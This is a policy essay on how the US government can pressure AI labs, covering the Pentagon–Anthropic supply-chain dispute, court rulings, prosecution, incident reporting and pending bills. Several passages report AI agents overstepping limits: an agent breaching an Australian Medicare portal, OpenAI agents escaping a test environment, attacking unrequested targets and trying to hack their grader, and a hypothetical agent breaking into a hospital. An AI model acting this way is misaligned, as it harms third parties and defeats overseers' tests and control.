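American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms gave military users more freedom than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

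These limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. From December to early March, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emailed each other arguments and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

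Michael thought a company could not sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things", as Lazarus quotes him. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

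If Parnell was right, the limits would have barely restricted what the military did. The argument was mostly about who sets such limits. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a say over lawful operations, while Anthropic did not trust the law to rule out everything it considered dangerous.

### From ultimatum to designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

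At 3:47 pm on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence.

After these announcements, Michael wrote the main justification, a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He thought the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links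 this complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The email seems inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A more charitable reading is that Michael thought the danger came from the contract terms, so a deal would have removed it.

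### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on August 27. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update.

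Lin found that officials had actually been punishing Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. She also ruled that they should have heard from the company first, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban too, but left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts lawfully.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one through training.

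The majority also found no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause important military operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk Congress meant. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

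The rulings can both stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including through its contractors, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider boycott and the government-wide ban.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticises the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, since it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s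 Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

The September ruling would also help Commerce defend a sudden export control. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards because it needed to move quickly. However, the majority treated a company's refusal as a good reason not to buy from it. Stopping the company from selling to others for the same reason would be much harder to justify.

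### Did the pressure change Anthropic's position?

Anthropic kept its two remaining limits despite the ultimatum and the designation. It told the San Francisco court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took effect again.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide the Pentagon with AI. This is how procurement pressure normally works. A buyer who dislikes one company's terms goes to a competitor, and the first company can keep its terms if it can bear the loss.

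In June, by contrast, Anthropic met the Commerce Department's conditions within 18 days. Export controls had taken its best models away from all its customers, while the Pentagon's measures affected only part of its business, and a judge suspended most of them within about a month. But Commerce's demands, a better safeguard and closer contact with officials, were also easier to meet. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop limits that the company said were part of the reason it was founded. A lab that accepts demands like Commerce's under pressure may still refuse one like the Pentagon's, even if officials use export controls.

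### Could officials use the Defense Production Act?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of their other business. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but chose the supply chain designation instead. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

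The act's power over orders can help the government get a product, so it would have been little use in June, when officials wanted a company to withdraw one. It is also uncertain whether the government could use that power to demand a product on terms the company does not offer to anyone.

Another part of the act lets the government collect information from industry, and it may be more useful for AI safety. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the power remains in the act. It could give officials a legal basis for requiring some reports from labs, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

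### What could the Justice Department do?

Michael mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool, though he named no particular law in the remarks Stan reports. The department already plays a part in export controls, because it prosecutes people who wilfully violate them. Several more general laws could also apply to a lab:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation.
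- Fraud laws cover a company that lies to investors or customers about how safe its models are.
- The False Claims Act allows the government to recover triple damages from a company that knowingly deceives it to get paid.
- Lying to federal officials about a matter they are responsible for is a crime if the lie is deliberate and important enough to affect their decisions.
- Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including an agreement between labs to slow down together.

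Suppose a lab tells an AI agent to test the security of the lab's network, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers instead. The hospital could sue for its losses, but a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the break-in, which would be difficult if no one at the lab expected it. It would be much easier to prosecute an executive who then told federal investigators that the break-in never happened.

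None of these laws makes it a crime to refuse a voluntary request. On the known facts, prosecutors would have had little to charge Anthropic with for leaving Fable 5 online that Friday afternoon. Criminal cases also take months or years, so prosecution is a poor way to stop an urgent danger. It is harder to abuse, though, because prosecutors must convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

But an investigation can put pressure on a company long before any trial. A lab planning to go public would have to consider what to tell investors about it, and many labs would rather settle. Courts have much less control over this early stage, so a threat to investigate an uncooperative lab could be open to the same abuse as a threat of export controls.

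### Incident reports and the December deadlines

Export controls do little about accidents inside a lab. Michael's new reporting system could help with these, because officials cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about.

The task force's leaders had warned companies about late notification, and an incident in Australia shows why. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

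A reporting system would be most useful if it set a deadline and clearly defined which incidents count. It should also specify who else must be told, because a prompt report to the US government would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

Because the task force has no statutory authority, a lab may break no law by staying silent about an incident. Deliberately lying in a report may be a crime, so a cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safest to report little or nothing.

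The White House has set deadlines for some of the companies' other promises. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, twelve days before the task force's 120-day review ends.

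These dates make the White House Accord more concrete than it was in September, because officials can now see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. But according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, companies appeared free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who asks few questions. The accord's effectiveness depends largely on the January standards and on whether auditors can report a serious problem to someone outside the company.

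The deadlines also suggest that the administration was still relying mainly on voluntary commitments in December, two months after Michael defended export controls.

### A request to pause research

The National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have tried simply asking labs to cooperate. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from early December. According to the report, the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA.

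OpenAI and Anthropic each used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they wrote that they had told the government first and were withholding their methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

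Voluntary cooperation therefore gave the government much, though perhaps not all, of what it asked for. The companies shared a dangerous discovery before making it public, even after what happened to Anthropic in June. That is mildly encouraging for Michael's reporting system, although it is easier for a company to tell officials about a weakness in someone else's cryptography than to admit one in its own product.

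Export controls would be poorly suited to this problem, because American staff could continue the research inside the United States. A request can cover all of the research if the lab agrees.

A request can also be unwise, and outsiders may never hear about it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but not slow down. She pointed out that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, a pause at two American companies would mainly delay the people trying to fix the weaknesses.

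### How the existing powers compare

| Means | Legal basis | Speed | What it reaches | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | A 2018 law, though its use on hosted models is disputed | Hours | Foreigners' access, and sometimes everyone's | Courts, but only on narrow grounds |
| Ending a contract | Strong, because the government can choose its suppliers | Days to months | The government's own use | Courts, under contract and procurement law |
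| Supply chain designation | Two procurement laws, with different results in court | Days | Military systems and contractors' work on them | Courts, with notice to Congress under at least one of the laws |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law, untested for this purpose | Probably days | Supply to the government, and some reporting | Courts |
| Prosecution | Criminal law | Months or years | Crimes such as fraud, but not mere refusal | Judges and juries |
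| Incident reports and the accord | Voluntary promises | Depends on the company | Accidents and controls inside labs | Officials, and auditors the companies hire |
| Informal request | None needed | Immediate | Anything the lab agrees to | Often nobody outside |

Michael's preference for export controls is understandable, because they are the only power compared here that has quickly forced a lab to withdraw a model from the public. But when the danger comes from lawful work inside a lab, officials can only ask the lab to cooperate, unless Congress gives them a new power.

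### Why do some labs want regulation?

Michael is suspicious of labs that ask for regulation, but he seems to share some of their concern about the technology. He told The Information, "You can’t give models the control over humans."

Days before the June directive, Amodei had asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models. Parekh (2026) says in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Amodei should be careful what he wishes for. That is a little unfair, because a power with public rules is quite different from a private letter.

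Amodei went further on September 12, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In Parekh's summary, Amodei argues that AI has been helping to build the next generation of AI since roughly this summer, and could outrun people's ability to control it. Amodei also cited an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he predicted that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over large parts of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

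He proposed three steps:

1. Labs would give outside safety evaluators desks, laptops and the same access as employees, and let them publish their findings with limited redactions. Anthropic committed to doing this itself.
2. The United States would regulate all its frontier labs, so that no company loses out by slowing down. A model that reached a dangerous capability would have to pass a safety check before release. For example, one that could break out of common test environments would need certified evidence that it behaves as intended.
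3. Countries would seek international agreements, starting with a ban on using AI for biological weapons. Amodei thought a full global pause was unlikely any time soon.

Amodei also wants stricter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Michael supports export controls against foreign rivals too, but he also wants to use them on American labs.

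The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call to slow down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to the idea two days earlier, and Parekh sides with him. Huang has a commercial interest in faster development, and the leading labs have a commercial interest in rules that keep competitors behind them.

Michael's suspicion has some basis. A rule that slows every lab equally could protect whichever lab is already ahead, and large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. But the proposal would also restrict Anthropic, which began with a step that binds only itself. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A rule can benefit both a lab and the public, so its details matter more than its supporters'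 motives.

Labs also have a reason to want a law instead of voluntary cooperation. If they agree among themselves to slow down, they may violate antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. Without one, the Justice Department could in principle prosecute the labs for an agreement that other parts of the government wanted.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. The table shows how they differ, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

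| Proposal | Main difference | Stage or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Gives the regulator powers without setting binding federal safety standards | A revised version of an earlier proposal |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Concentrates on the moment of release |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | A discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would take 18 months to start |

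The MONITOR Act comes closest to formalizing what OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6. A company would at least know that it needed approval, whereas the White House denied that OpenAI needed it. But requiring approval before release might not have prevented the events of June, because Amazon's researchers found the weakness only after the model was released. A regulator would still need a way to act on evidence found after release.

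The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the dangers that export controls miss. Evaluators inside a company could notice a problem during training, and liability would give developers a reason to prevent an agent from attacking someone else's computers, even if nobody intended the attack. A limit on capability growth would go even further but would be the hardest of these measures to design. Amodei thinks labs could get around limits on computing power more easily than limits based on what a model can do.

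The FRONTIER Act would require less of the labs, so it might be easier to pass, but without binding standards the labs might not know what makes a model too dangerous to release. This uncertainty was also one of the main complaints about the June directive.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and the president signed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until July 2028.
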